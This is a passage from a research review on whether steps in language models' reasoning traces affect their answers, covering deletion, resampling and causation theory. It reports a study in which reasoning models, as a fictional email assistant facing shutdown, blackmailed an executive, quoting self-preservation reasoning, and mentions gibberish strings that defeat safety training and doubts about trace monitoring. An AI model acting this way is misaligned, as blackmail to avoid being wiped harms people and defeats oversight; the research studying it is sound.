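Some of the improvement may come from traces that would otherwise have run out of context. Of 480 standard Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems, 31 reached the context limit, and 26 of those were stuck in loops. Deletion frees space and can remove the text that the model is repeating. The paper also treats the fall in tokens as a fall in context length, so the last column may include text that the model wrote and then deleted.

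The effect of deletion depends heavily on which passages are removed. Zheng and colleagues also tried two methods that delete the tokens with the lowest attention scores, which measure how much the model draws on each token. On Qwen3-8B, these methods lowered average accuracy by 2.2 and 6.6 points and made responses 7–9% longer because the model fell into loops. When Gemini chose the deletions during reasoning, it often removed useful clues that the model then had to work out again, and a test of only the final answer would miss this extra reasoning.

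The 8-billion-parameter version also chose deletions for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a 685-billion-parameter model from a different family. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose from 83.5% to 85.9%, and responses were 46% shorter. The small model had no access to the large one's activations, so it must have identified disposable passages from the text alone.

### How small the core is

These experiments suggest that a minority of steps is often enough to give the right answer, at least in mathematics, though those steps can hold most of the text. The fifth of steps left after Li and colleagues' deletion held about 60% of the tokens, and Yuan and colleagues' pruned traces kept 69%. Yu and colleagues found the smallest core, about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's words on MATH-500, but they had the answer key. On AIME, the core was 54% of the words for DeepSeek-R1 and 86% for QwQ-32B-Preview, so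 the evidence for a small core is much weaker on hard problems.

Answers still stated in the remaining text could explain many of the successes. They probably account for most of the leave-one-out results and part of the gap between graph pruning and truncation. Structured Thoughts deliberately keeps every conclusion. Li and colleagues' method may also keep a statement of the answer, since it selects steps by predictability, not content. A better test would delete every statement of the answer from the remaining text, then compare accuracy with the no-trace score.

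Copying is less likely to explain Free()LM's results. On hard problems, models tend to reach their first answer late in the trace, so many of the deletions probably happen before there is an answer to copy. The results are therefore better evidence that later reasoning can do without much of the earlier text, although the model may rebuild some of the deleted content.

A trace may contain more than one small set of steps that is enough for a correct answer. The first step was enough for QwQ-32B to answer correctly in more than half of its correct MATH-500 traces, and the last 5% was enough for an outside judge in every trace tested. These two parts of a trace don't overlap, so finding a few steps that are enough doesn't show that the model relied on them.

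## Why a removable step may still have mattered

In the leave-one-out tests described earlier, deleting one step from a finished trace seldom changed the model's answer. But a step can help cause the answer even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged, so these results don't show that most steps did nothing. Philosophers of causation explained why decades ago, using examples about assassins and broken bottles.

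### Causes with backups

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis started from the idea that a cause makes a difference. One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis held that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins, A and B, who both aim at a dictator. A shoots him, and B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. A's shot caused the death, but the death doesn't depend on it, because B would have killed the dictator if A had not fired.

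Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause operates and keeps a backup from operating. In overdetermination, two causes both operate and either would have been enough, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Dyrkolbotn (2017) warns in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that both terms tend to be hard to define exactly, but both patterns are easy to find in traces.

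Lewis explained the assassins case by tracing a chain of dependence. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. When Lewis asks what would have happened without an event, he keeps history the same up to that event and lets the rest unfold. A deletion test also keeps everything the model wrote after the deleted step, which is like removing A's trigger pull but leaving the bullet in the air.

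### How a deleted step can leave no gap

A step may be removable only because another step supplies the same result, as step 4 of the pen trace does for step 3. Removing steps in groups would reveal the overlap, but a 60-step trace has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three to test.

A step may be removable because later steps repeat its content. Steps 7 to 10 contain £12 only because earlier steps did, but once those later steps are written, step 3 can be removed without losing the figure.

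A step can also shape later steps without producing a result that they copy. Step 1 restates the question. If it had said that each pen costs £2, the model might well have multiplied 18 by £2 and answered £36. Deleting step 1 from the finished trace wouldn't reveal step 1's influence, because steps 2 and 3 already use the correct reading.

Following chains of influence can exaggerate a step's importance, though. The encyclopedia describes a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the walk to continue, but it seems odd to say that the boulder caused the rest of the walk. Lewis accepted that it did, while other philosophers take the example as evidence that causation doesn't always pass along a chain. Step 5 of the pen trace, which introduces £36, is like the boulder. It led to step 6, which protected the final answer, but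 without those two steps the model would probably still have ended on £12.

### Freezing the backup

Later accounts write the possible causes as variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. The pen trace needs four variables, leaving out step 4 for simplicity. S is 1 if step 3 states £12, L is 1 if later steps restate it, B is 1 if the model does the sum itself while replying, and A is 1 if it answers £12. Suppose the later steps only copy step 3, and the model does the sum itself only when the text doesn't contain the result:

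L = S

B = 1 − max(S, L)

A = max(S, L, B)

The table applies three tests to step 3.

| Test | S | L | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace as written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete step 3 and keep the later text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prevent step 3 and let the model continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prevent step 3 and also keep B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deletion test does not detect the influence of step 3 because the copies remain. Rerunning the model from just before step 3, and having it continue without that step, removes the copies, but then the backup takes over. Only the last test shows that step 3 was a cause.

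This last test follows a procedure used by Halpern and Pearl in *Causes and Explanations* and by other philosophers. In the encyclopedia's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had still missed, as it actually did, the bottle would have survived, so her throw was the cause. Halpern's later version of the definition also holds other factors at their actual values, according to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026).

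This procedure fails if both rocks hit at once, because the bottle breaks anyway when Billy's hit is held in place. Hitchcock, another philosopher in this tradition, allows the researcher to suppose that Billy didn't throw. For the pen trace, the equivalent is to remove every other source of £12 and then test step 3.

This is difficult to apply to a real model because nobody can simply switch off a calculation that the model might do while replying. Researchers can get close by choosing problems that the model fails without written working, since B is then 0. On easy questions, where traces look most redundant, we therefore learn the least about what caused the answer by testing without a step.

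In 2000, Lewis proposed a different test, altering the cause slightly instead of removing it. In one of his examples, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so only a different order from the major would have changed what they did. A researcher could apply this test to a reasoning trace by changing £12 to £14 in step 3 only, then in step 4 only, and seeing which change the final answer reflects. If it reflects neither, the model may have ignored both steps, or it may have noticed the inconsistency and redone the sum.

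### A check with no error to catch

A check is useful when it corrects an error, but most traces don't contain one. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, gets 920 right on its first answer, and then checks every answer. The checks correct 40 of the 80 wrong answers but change five right answers to wrong ones, so the model finishes with 955 right answers.

If a researcher deletes the checks and has the model give its first answers, only 45 answers change (the 40 that the checks corrected and the five that they made wrong). The checks look removable in 95.5% of traces, but deleting them raises the number of errors from 45 to 80, an increase of 78%.

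The next table shows how the counts per 1,000 problems change with how often the first answer is right. In every case, checking corrects half of the wrong answers and makes one in 184 right answers wrong.

| First answers right | Answers changed by checks | Errors with checks | Errors without checks | Checks look removable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 920 | 45 | 45 | 80 | 95.5% |
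| 800 | 104 | 104 | 200 | 89.6% |
| 600 | 203 | 203 | 400 | 79.7% |

The number of errors with checks equals the number of changed answers only because the checks repair exactly half the wrong answers. When more than about 98.9% of first answers are right, the checks spoil more answers than they repair. So the same checking is harmful overthinking on a very easy set of problems but halves the errors on a hard one. A removability rate measured on easy problems is weak evidence of how useful the checks are on other problems.

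The invented figures are close to real ones. In Kang and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on MATH-500, the text after the first answer cut errors by two thirds, yet it could look removable in as many as 96.8% of traces.

In the encyclopedia's example of this problem, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The person who drinks it survives, but not because of the antidote. Similarly, when a model confirms an answer that was already right, the check isn't why the answer is right. The encyclopedia also separates claims about single events from general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". A particular check may do nothing to an answer even if checking generally reduces errors. A count of removable steps adds up claims about single events, but developers deciding whether to train a model to check less need to know the general effect of checking.

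Zhai and colleagues' theory of reasoning rules out useful checks by definition. At each step, the model can try to make progress, stop or idle, and verification counts as idling, which contributes nothing. A failed attempt at progress also contributes nothing, so it never leaves a mistake for a check to find. The theory may still explain why traces grow long, but it can't be evidence that checks are useless.

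### Dependence and production

Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that philosophers use one word for two relations, dependence and production. Dependence, the relation in Lewis's basic test, holds when the effect would not have happened without the cause. Production is harder to define, but it means helping to bring about the effect through a connected series of events. Hall calls his analysis of production speculative, but he is much more confident that the two relations are distinct.

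In the pen trace, step 3 produced £12, but the answer may not depend on it, because the model could have done the sum elsewhere. Step 6 produced no part of £12, but once the model had finished step 5, the answer depended on step 6, because that is where the model rejected £36. Hall calls this pattern double prevention, and a successful check works this way. So step 3 mattered and step 6 did not if "mattered" means helping to produce the answer, but the reverse may be true if it means that the answer depended on the step.

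Which relation matters depends on what someone wants from the trace. A developer who wants shorter traces needs to know about dependence, or whether the model would do as well without a step. Someone who reads a trace to learn how the model reached its answer is asking at least partly about production, and a step can have helped produce the answer even if the model could have reached it another way.

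### Whether the trace does the work

Researchers disagree about whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. The simplest sceptical view is that the answer is already fixed before the model writes its reasoning, so the text makes no difference. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that writing a trace improves accuracy, but argue that the improvement need not come from what the text means to a human reader.

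Kambhampati and colleagues draw their main evidence from maze experiments, published as *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mazes paired with records of how a search algorithm called A* had solved them. In some training sets, they swapped some or all of the records with those from other mazes. The models solved new mazes about equally well whether all the records were correct or all were swapped, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two. Reinforcement learning then improved the accuracy of models trained on swapped records, though their traces remained mostly invalid. The group also reports that language models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers did better on question-answering tasks than models fine-tuned on correct traces.

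They suggest that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(solves T given T + PA) > P(solves T given T)

PA doesn't need to make sense to a person. For example, strings of gibberish can make models ignore their safety training. On this account, which Kambhampati and colleagues call speculative, a trace helps by bringing the problem closer to what the model saw in training. They conclude that people should check solutions independently and not rely on traces to monitor models in safety-critical settings. They also note that researchers who favour such monitoring call the link between traces and answers fragile.

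In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) conclude that the length of a reasoning trace reflects how unfamiliar a problem is, and that methods for shortening traces may therefore rest on a flawed premise. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes with records of A* search, and the length of each record measures the maze's difficulty exactly. The model solved 80% of new mazes of the same type, and the length of its traces roughly followed the difficulty. On mazes from a different generator, trace length no longer followed difficulty. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only five, and on some of them it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

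These experiments show that a trace can look like reasoning without working as reasoning, but they don't show that this is true of large reasoning models. A model trained on swapped records gets no useful information from them, so it has to learn to find paths without it. A model trained on matching records may learn to use them. Most of Palod and colleagues' long traces on empty grids came from failures on a kind of input the model had never seen. Even when a trace's length is unrelated to the problem's difficulty, the answer can depend closely on the trace. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that large reasoning models did need longer traces for harder questions, although shorter attempts at the same question were more often right.

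The opposing view is that on hard problems the model carries out its calculation in the trace, so the trace can't be for display. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of successive operations before it has to write something. For a longer calculation, it has to store intermediate results in the text, much as a person doing long division writes them on paper.

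Several results fit this view. Guan and colleagues' models did far worse on AIME problems without a trace, and Xu and colleagues' probe couldn't decode the answer to a counting task until the model had almost finished counting. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking needed an average prefix of 1.0 step on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 30.5 steps on the hardest. But a model would also do worse without the extra text if that text helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning, so only the counting result is strong evidence against Kambhampati and colleagues' account.

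The table sets out what each view predicts for a model trained on ordinary traces.

| Test | The answer is settled before the trace | The text helps, whatever it means | The text carries out the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole trace | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Substitute a fluent trace from another problem | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy may stay high | Accuracy falls |
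| Change one intermediate result | Answer stays the same | Answer usually stays the same | Answer changes, unless the model notices |
| Probe the activations early in the trace | Answer is readable | No clear prediction | Answer is not readable until the model has worked it out |

Changing an intermediate result is the most useful of these tests because it separates text that helps by its meaning from text that helps in some other way. Each view could also be right for different problems, which would fit the contrast that Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions. Even within one trace, the model might need the first few steps to do a calculation, and the rest might repeat the result.

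### What would show that a step did nothing

To show that a step had no influence, a researcher has to restart the model just before that step, sample many continuations with and without it, and find that the answers follow the same distribution. Comparing single answers isn't enough, because a step could lower the chance of a right answer from 95% to 80% and still leave most individual answers the same. In Lewis's account of causation for chance events, an effect similarly depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it.

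This comparison needs about 700 continuations of each kind to detect a fall from 90% to 85% reliably (four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level). Testing every step of a 60-step trace this way would take about 84,000 continuations. With 16 of each kind, chance alone could easily produce a ten-point gap.

Even if removing a step leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, the step may have mattered, because the model may write the same content a few steps later. The researcher therefore has to look for equivalent content in the new continuations, block it and compare again. The researcher can also change the step's content, or replace the step with neutral text of the same length in case the model benefits from the extra tokens whatever they contain. If the step checks an answer, the sample has to include problems on which the first answer was wrong.

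Probabilities can also mislead in the other direction. In the encyclopedia's examples, Billy's throw raises the chance that the bottle breaks, although Suzy's rock breaks it, and surgery lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack but causes one. Similarly, a bad detour in a trace could lower the chance of a right answer in general but still lead the model to the right method on one occasion. Comparing distributions shows how a step changed the odds at that point, which may differ from what it did in the original run.

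If a step passes all these tests, we can reasonably conclude that any influence it had on the answer, for that model and problem, was too small for the tests to detect. A developer who only wants shorter traces needs only the first comparison, because a step can be removed if the model does as well without it, even if that step led to the original answer.

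## Regenerating the trace without a given step

Researchers can measure how much a step influenced the answer by restarting the model partway through a trace and letting it finish many times, a method called resampling. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used it in *Thought Anchors* to score individual sentences. For each sentence S, they generate 100 continuations from just before S, where the model is free to write something other than S, and 100 more from just after it.

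They compare the final answers from the two sets with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is the share of continuations without S that end on answer a, and Q(a) is the same share for continuations with S. The divergence is zero when the two sets have the same mix of answers.

A model that restarts just before S often writes S again, or a paraphrase of it. Bogdan and colleagues discard those continuations and keep the ones whose first new sentence, T, means something different:

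importance(S) = D( p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

They compare the meanings of sentences by using a small model to turn each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. They count two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

The table gives invented results for step 6 of the pen trace, where the model rejects £36.

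| Continuations | Number | End on £12 | End on £36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 kept | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Restarted before step 6 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Of these, next step also rejects £36 | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| Of these, next step does something else | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The score for all 100 restarted continuations is 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.96) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.04) ≈ 0.09. The score for only the 20 that did something else is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.96) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.04) ≈ 1.27. Without the filter, step 6 looks unimportant because the model usually rejects £36 anyway.

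The KL score is never negative, so a step that makes a right answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) instead scores a step by its advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how much an action improves the expected outcome. In the pen example, step 6 raises the chance of a right answer from 85% to 96%, so its advantage is 11 percentage points.

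### Plans, doubts and arithmetic

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Hardly any sentence could change the mix of answers on a problem that the model always solves. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, giving 20 traces with an average of 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing, expressing doubt or checking.

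Sentences that planned, expressed doubt or backtracked had the highest importance of the common types. Computation, the most common type at about a third of all sentences, scored lower, as did recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer before and after each sentence of the same traces, computation ranked highest. One of their problems, finding how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, shows why. The model first reasoned that five hexadecimal digits of four bits each make 20, but the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number into decimal, and the arithmetic that followed gave the right answer, 19. The share of resampled continuations that ended correctly fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then jumped at sentence 13. Forcing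 an immediate answer missed the jump because the model had not yet done the conversion. Forced answers therefore credit the sentence where a result appears rather than the one that made it likely, which resampling identifies.

Resampling can also show how one or two sentences can lead to a long run of checks. On a question about the page numbers of a 488-page book, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raised the chance of each of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points. The calculation just before it raised those chances by 16 to 28 points.

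Bogdan and colleagues left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so their results provide little evidence about the part of a trace that people usually call overthinking. Among the sentences they ranked, self-checking ones, which tend to come in the second half of a trace, mattered less than plans and doubts, and statements of the final answer mattered least.

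Ten problems is a small sample, and scores are noisy when few continuations differ from the original sentence. The noise mostly raises scores. With two possible answers and no real effect, the expected score is roughly (1/100 + 1/n)/2, where n is the number of differing continuations, or about 0.055 when n is 10. The model regenerates computation sentences in nearly the same form most often, so noise should inflate their scores more than those of plans, and it can't explain why plans scored higher.

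Two attention-based measures agree only loosely with resampling. For one, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed. Across pairs of sentences, this measure's average correlation with resampling was 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces.

### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence doesn't remove its idea if the model writes the idea later anyway. In the pen example, the model skips its rejection of £36 in step 6 but rejects £36 in step 8. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how hard an idea is to remove in *Thought Branches*. They restart the model at the chosen sentence, search the new continuation for the sentence most similar to it, and restart again from there if the match is close enough. A sentence's resilience is the number of times its content returns before a continuation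 leaves it out.

They then define a stricter importance score, which uses only continuations in which nothing like S appears at any later point:

importance++(S) = D( p(answer | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

Macar and colleagues mainly test decisions that have no correct answer. In one test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe it. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

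Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. They stopped reappearing after about one to four attempts, and their stricter importance score was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences planning the blackmail scored higher. The original importance score was about the same for every type of sentence, so the difference appeared only when removed ideas were kept from reappearing. Macar and colleagues don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because they observed only text.

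The stricter score has a selection problem. A trace that never contains a plan to blackmail anyone is very unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is absent. If something later in the trace turns the model away from blackmail, the score still attributes the difference to the original plan sentence. The problem would be worse in mathematics. Continuations of the pen trace that never mention £12 mostly end on another answer, so step 3 would look vital even if nearly every rerun reached £12.

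### Edits the model could have written itself

Many older experiments tested a trace by inserting handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting sentences the model itself produced at the same point. For example, they generated many possible next sentences and chose one that expressed doubt. They also tried sentences from other models and from the model's other traces.

In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the final decision very little. Sentences the model generated in place had larger effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour. Handwritten sentences tended to be generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model's own sentences fitted what it had just written, such as "However, that's speculative" after a guess about who might hold a passcode.

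Immediate reactions to the model's own sentences and to handwritten ones differed much less than the final decisions did. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67.4% of its own sentences and 64.7% of the handwritten ones. It ignored 11.4% of its own and 24.5% of the handwritten ones. A model may often respond to a sentence it didn't write and then return to its earlier plan.

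On MATH problems, the model's immediate reactions showed the opposite pattern. It ignored 32.3% of its own sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones, and it changed its plan after 55.1% of its own and 64.7% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on context. The advantage of in-place sentences is therefore well supported for decisions but uncertain for mathematical traces, the main subject of the overthinking literature.

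### True and decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, ask whether a model uses a step at all. They call a step true thinking if it affects the model's prediction and decorative if its effect is minimal. They force an answer straight after the step instead of resampling. To alter a step, they add a random number between −3 and 3 to each number in it, or delete the step if it contains no numbers.

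They do this twice, with the earlier steps intact and with the figures in the earlier steps altered as well. If y is the answer that the model gives after its full trace, then

N = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

F = P(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|N| + |F|)

Suppose the pen model has a 94% probability of answering £12 when step 4 is intact and 92% when it is altered. N is then 0.02, which is small because step 4 only confirms a figure that step 3 already gives. When steps 1 to 3 contain wrong figures, the probabilities are 60% and 10%, so F is 0.5 and the score is 0.26. With those errors, the model can no longer get the right figure from step 3, so the second comparison can detect a step that repeats an earlier result, whereas a leave-one-out test would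 miss it.

The current version of the paper covers eleven models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps from a 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored above 0.3.

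A low score doesn't always mean that a step is decorative. On a hard problem, the model can't answer immediately after the first step of a long calculation, whether or not the figures in that step are right. P(y) is therefore near zero in all four cases, and so is the score, although the whole solution may depend on the step. Forced answers can miss the importance of such steps in Bogdan and colleagues' experiments too. This limitation would also help explain why Zhao and colleagues find higher scores later in a trace. The share of steps that have no effect is probably lower than the published figures, especially on harder problems.

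Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy on MATH. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on traces shortened this way. They report a 66% cut in its reasoning tokens on MATH, but their table shows a 33% cut, from 732 to 488. The smaller model's accuracy stayed at 88%.

Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether the score reflects something inside the model. They averaged the activations of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. They then added this difference to the activations of other steps, or subtracted it from them. They tried to make the model follow the error in an altered step when it had originally ignored the step and answered correctly, and to make it ignore the step when it had originally followed the error.

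For the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on AMC problems, adding the direction made the model go wrong in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% for a random direction of the same size. This is good evidence that the direction controls whether this model uses a step. The effect was weaker in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 17.6%, and increasing that model's attention to the step worked better. The second version of the test is less convincing because random directions also corrected many answers. On AIME problems, for example, the reverse direction corrected 91.2% of a Nemotron model's errors and a random one corrected 76.5%. Each figure is for the layer with the largest effect.

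Zhao and colleagues also tried steering on correct checks that the model had written and then ignored. Adding the direction to those checks recovered the right answer in up to 51% of cases, so a decorative check can contain information the model could have used.

### The first attempt

Liao, Chen and colleagues, in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the first step has an outsized influence on the answer. They define the first step as everything up to the first "Alternatively", usually a whole first attempt at the problem. They collected 64 traces from a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on each of 38 AIME questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They also had the model answer from the first step alone.

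The final answer was right 79.7% of the time when that early answer was right and 39.7% of the time when it was wrong. Part of this gap comes from difficulty, since easier questions produce more correct early answers and more correct final ones. But the gap remained when the questions were split into three difficulty bands, and on the hardest questions accuracy was 56.7% after a right early answer and 14.0% after a wrong one. The model went on to write about 8,200 tokens after a right early answer and 11,300 after a wrong one, a reduction of only about a quarter.

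Liao and colleagues then tested the effect of an error directly. They took the model's own correct write-up of a solution, removed the stated answer, and presented the rest as the model's first step. In a second version, they also changed any remaining instances of the answer in the working by 1 or 10. The model continued from the word "Alternatively".

| Model | Accuracy after correct start | Accuracy after altered start |
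|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 32B | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0% | 78.7% |

The two larger models recovered from most of the errors, so the text after a bad start was useful. The experiment shows that a wrong start is harmful, but it doesn't compare the start with other positions. Liao and colleagues infer that the first step is special partly because its wording is closest to the final conclusion, but a complete first attempt would resemble a conclusion regardless of how much it influenced the rest of the trace.

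Its value was more modest in a practical test. They generated 64 openings of 512 tokens, used a separate scoring model to choose the best 16, and had the reasoning model finish those. Taking the most common answer from these 16 traces was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than using 16 ordinary traces, depending on the model. Compared with using 64 full traces, the method took less than 30% of the tokens, and its accuracy ranged from 0.8 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

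### Why deletion and regeneration disagree

Most of a trace looks unnecessary when steps are deleted from it, but some of the same steps look decisive when the model regenerates the trace without them. The results differ mainly because deletion keeps the later text that a step helped to produce.

Part of the difference comes from answers still present in the text. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test without them in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They kept only problems that five models almost always failed without a trace. They cut each trace to its shortest sufficient prefix, removed sentences that gave away the answer, and then deleted other sentences one by one as long as at least four of five forced answers stayed correct. Between 18% and 31% of the prefix remained when they used the models' internal signals to choose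 the order of deletion, and 22% to 33% remained when the order was random. A small part of the prefix can therefore be enough even without copies of the answer. The order of deletion made little difference, which suggests that many different small sets of steps would be enough.

The next table compares this with three other tests.

| Study | Change to the trace | What the model writes next | Result |
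|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Delete one step | Answer only | 0.9% of steps changed the answer on MATH-500 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Delete as many sentences as possible | Answer only | 18–31% of the sufficient prefix survived |
| Zhao and colleagues | Alter the figures in one step | Answer only, straight after the step | About 30–60% of steps had almost no effect on MATH, for the three models above |
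| *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* | Replace one step with a corrupted one | Rest of the trace and the answer | Average necessity score of 0.41 |

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, a typical step scored 0.41, meaning that roughly four in ten regenerated traces failed after the researchers corrupted it. They interpret this as evidence of redundancy, because most reruns recovered and a pruned trace kept only steps with much higher scores. But 0.41 is a large effect beside the 0.9% from deletion, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because a corrupted step can mislead a model in a way that a missing one can't. The 0.41 also comes from only ten questions.

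The studies' different choices of problems widen the gap. Zhai and colleagues tested only traces that ended correctly, many of them on problems the models found easy. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems near the model's limit, where one change of plan could decide the outcome.

The tests also give different results for the end of a trace. The last few steps are usually enough by themselves to preserve the answer in a deletion test, but they have little effect under resampling. When Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, traces that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a refusal 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

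Some influences are too spread out for either method to find in a single step. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint and resampled. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than at one decisive sentence, so each sentence could look removable even though together they changed the answer.

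### What resampling costs and where it is fragile

Bogdan and colleagues' 20 traces contain about 2,900 sentences. With 100 continuations at each sentence and an average of about 2,100 tokens left to write, the experiment needed roughly 600 million tokens, over 7,000 times the length of the original traces. It would have needed twice as many if the continuations that start just after one sentence didn't also serve as the ones that start just before the next. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes this amount of computation as a drawback of the method. Macar and colleagues call it their main limitation and see resampling as a tool for later analysis because it is too slow to monitor a model while it works.

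With 100 continuations, if about half count as different from the original sentence and the model is right about half the time, only a shift in accuracy of roughly 24 percentage points or more can be detected reliably. Detecting smaller effects requires many more continuations or pooling results across sentences. For the job-candidate experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces per version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. This takes far less compute per trace, but it estimates the effect of a kind of sentence rather than the effect of one sentence in one trace.

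The scores also depend on the similarity threshold. Bogdan and colleagues set theirs at 0.8 because that was the median similarity between original and regenerated sentences, so about half of all regenerated sentences count as different. In the pen example, if a looser rule also counted 30 paraphrases of the rejection as different, and 29 of those continuations ended on £12, the importance of step 6 would fall from 1.27 to 0.29 without any change in the model's behaviour. A stricter rule would leave fewer continuations, so the scores would be noisier. Macar and colleagues also use the median, but with a different embedding model, so scores from the two papers aren't on the same scale.

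Sentences with similar wording can differ in mathematical meaning, but an embedding model may place "the total is £12" and "the total is £14" very close together. The filter would then discard the continuations in which the model calculated a different total, so the estimated importance of getting the sum right would be too low. This could partly explain why Bogdan and colleagues found plans more important than computation. Comparing the figures as well as the wording in each pair of sentences would show how much of the difference it explains.

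## Accuracy as reasoning gets longer

Resampling measures how one sentence affects the answer. To find out whether a model would be more accurate if it wrote more or less overall, researchers either compare the accuracy of finished traces of different lengths or make the model write more or less on the same question. Comparing finished traces can't by itself show that length caused a difference in accuracy, because long and short traces also differ in other ways.

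### Comparing long and short traces

Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's 450 MATH-500 traces by length into ten groups of 45. The table shows the share of correct answers in some of the groups.

| Model | Shortest group | Best group | Ninth group | Longest group | Average words, longest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| Distilled 7B model | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
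| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

DeepSeek-R1 was most accurate at around 250 to 320 words, and the longest fifth of its traces contained 42 of its 91 errors. Hu and colleagues describe accuracy rising, peaking and then falling as a consistent finding across studies. The two Qwen models fit this pattern less well because their accuracy recovers in the longest group.

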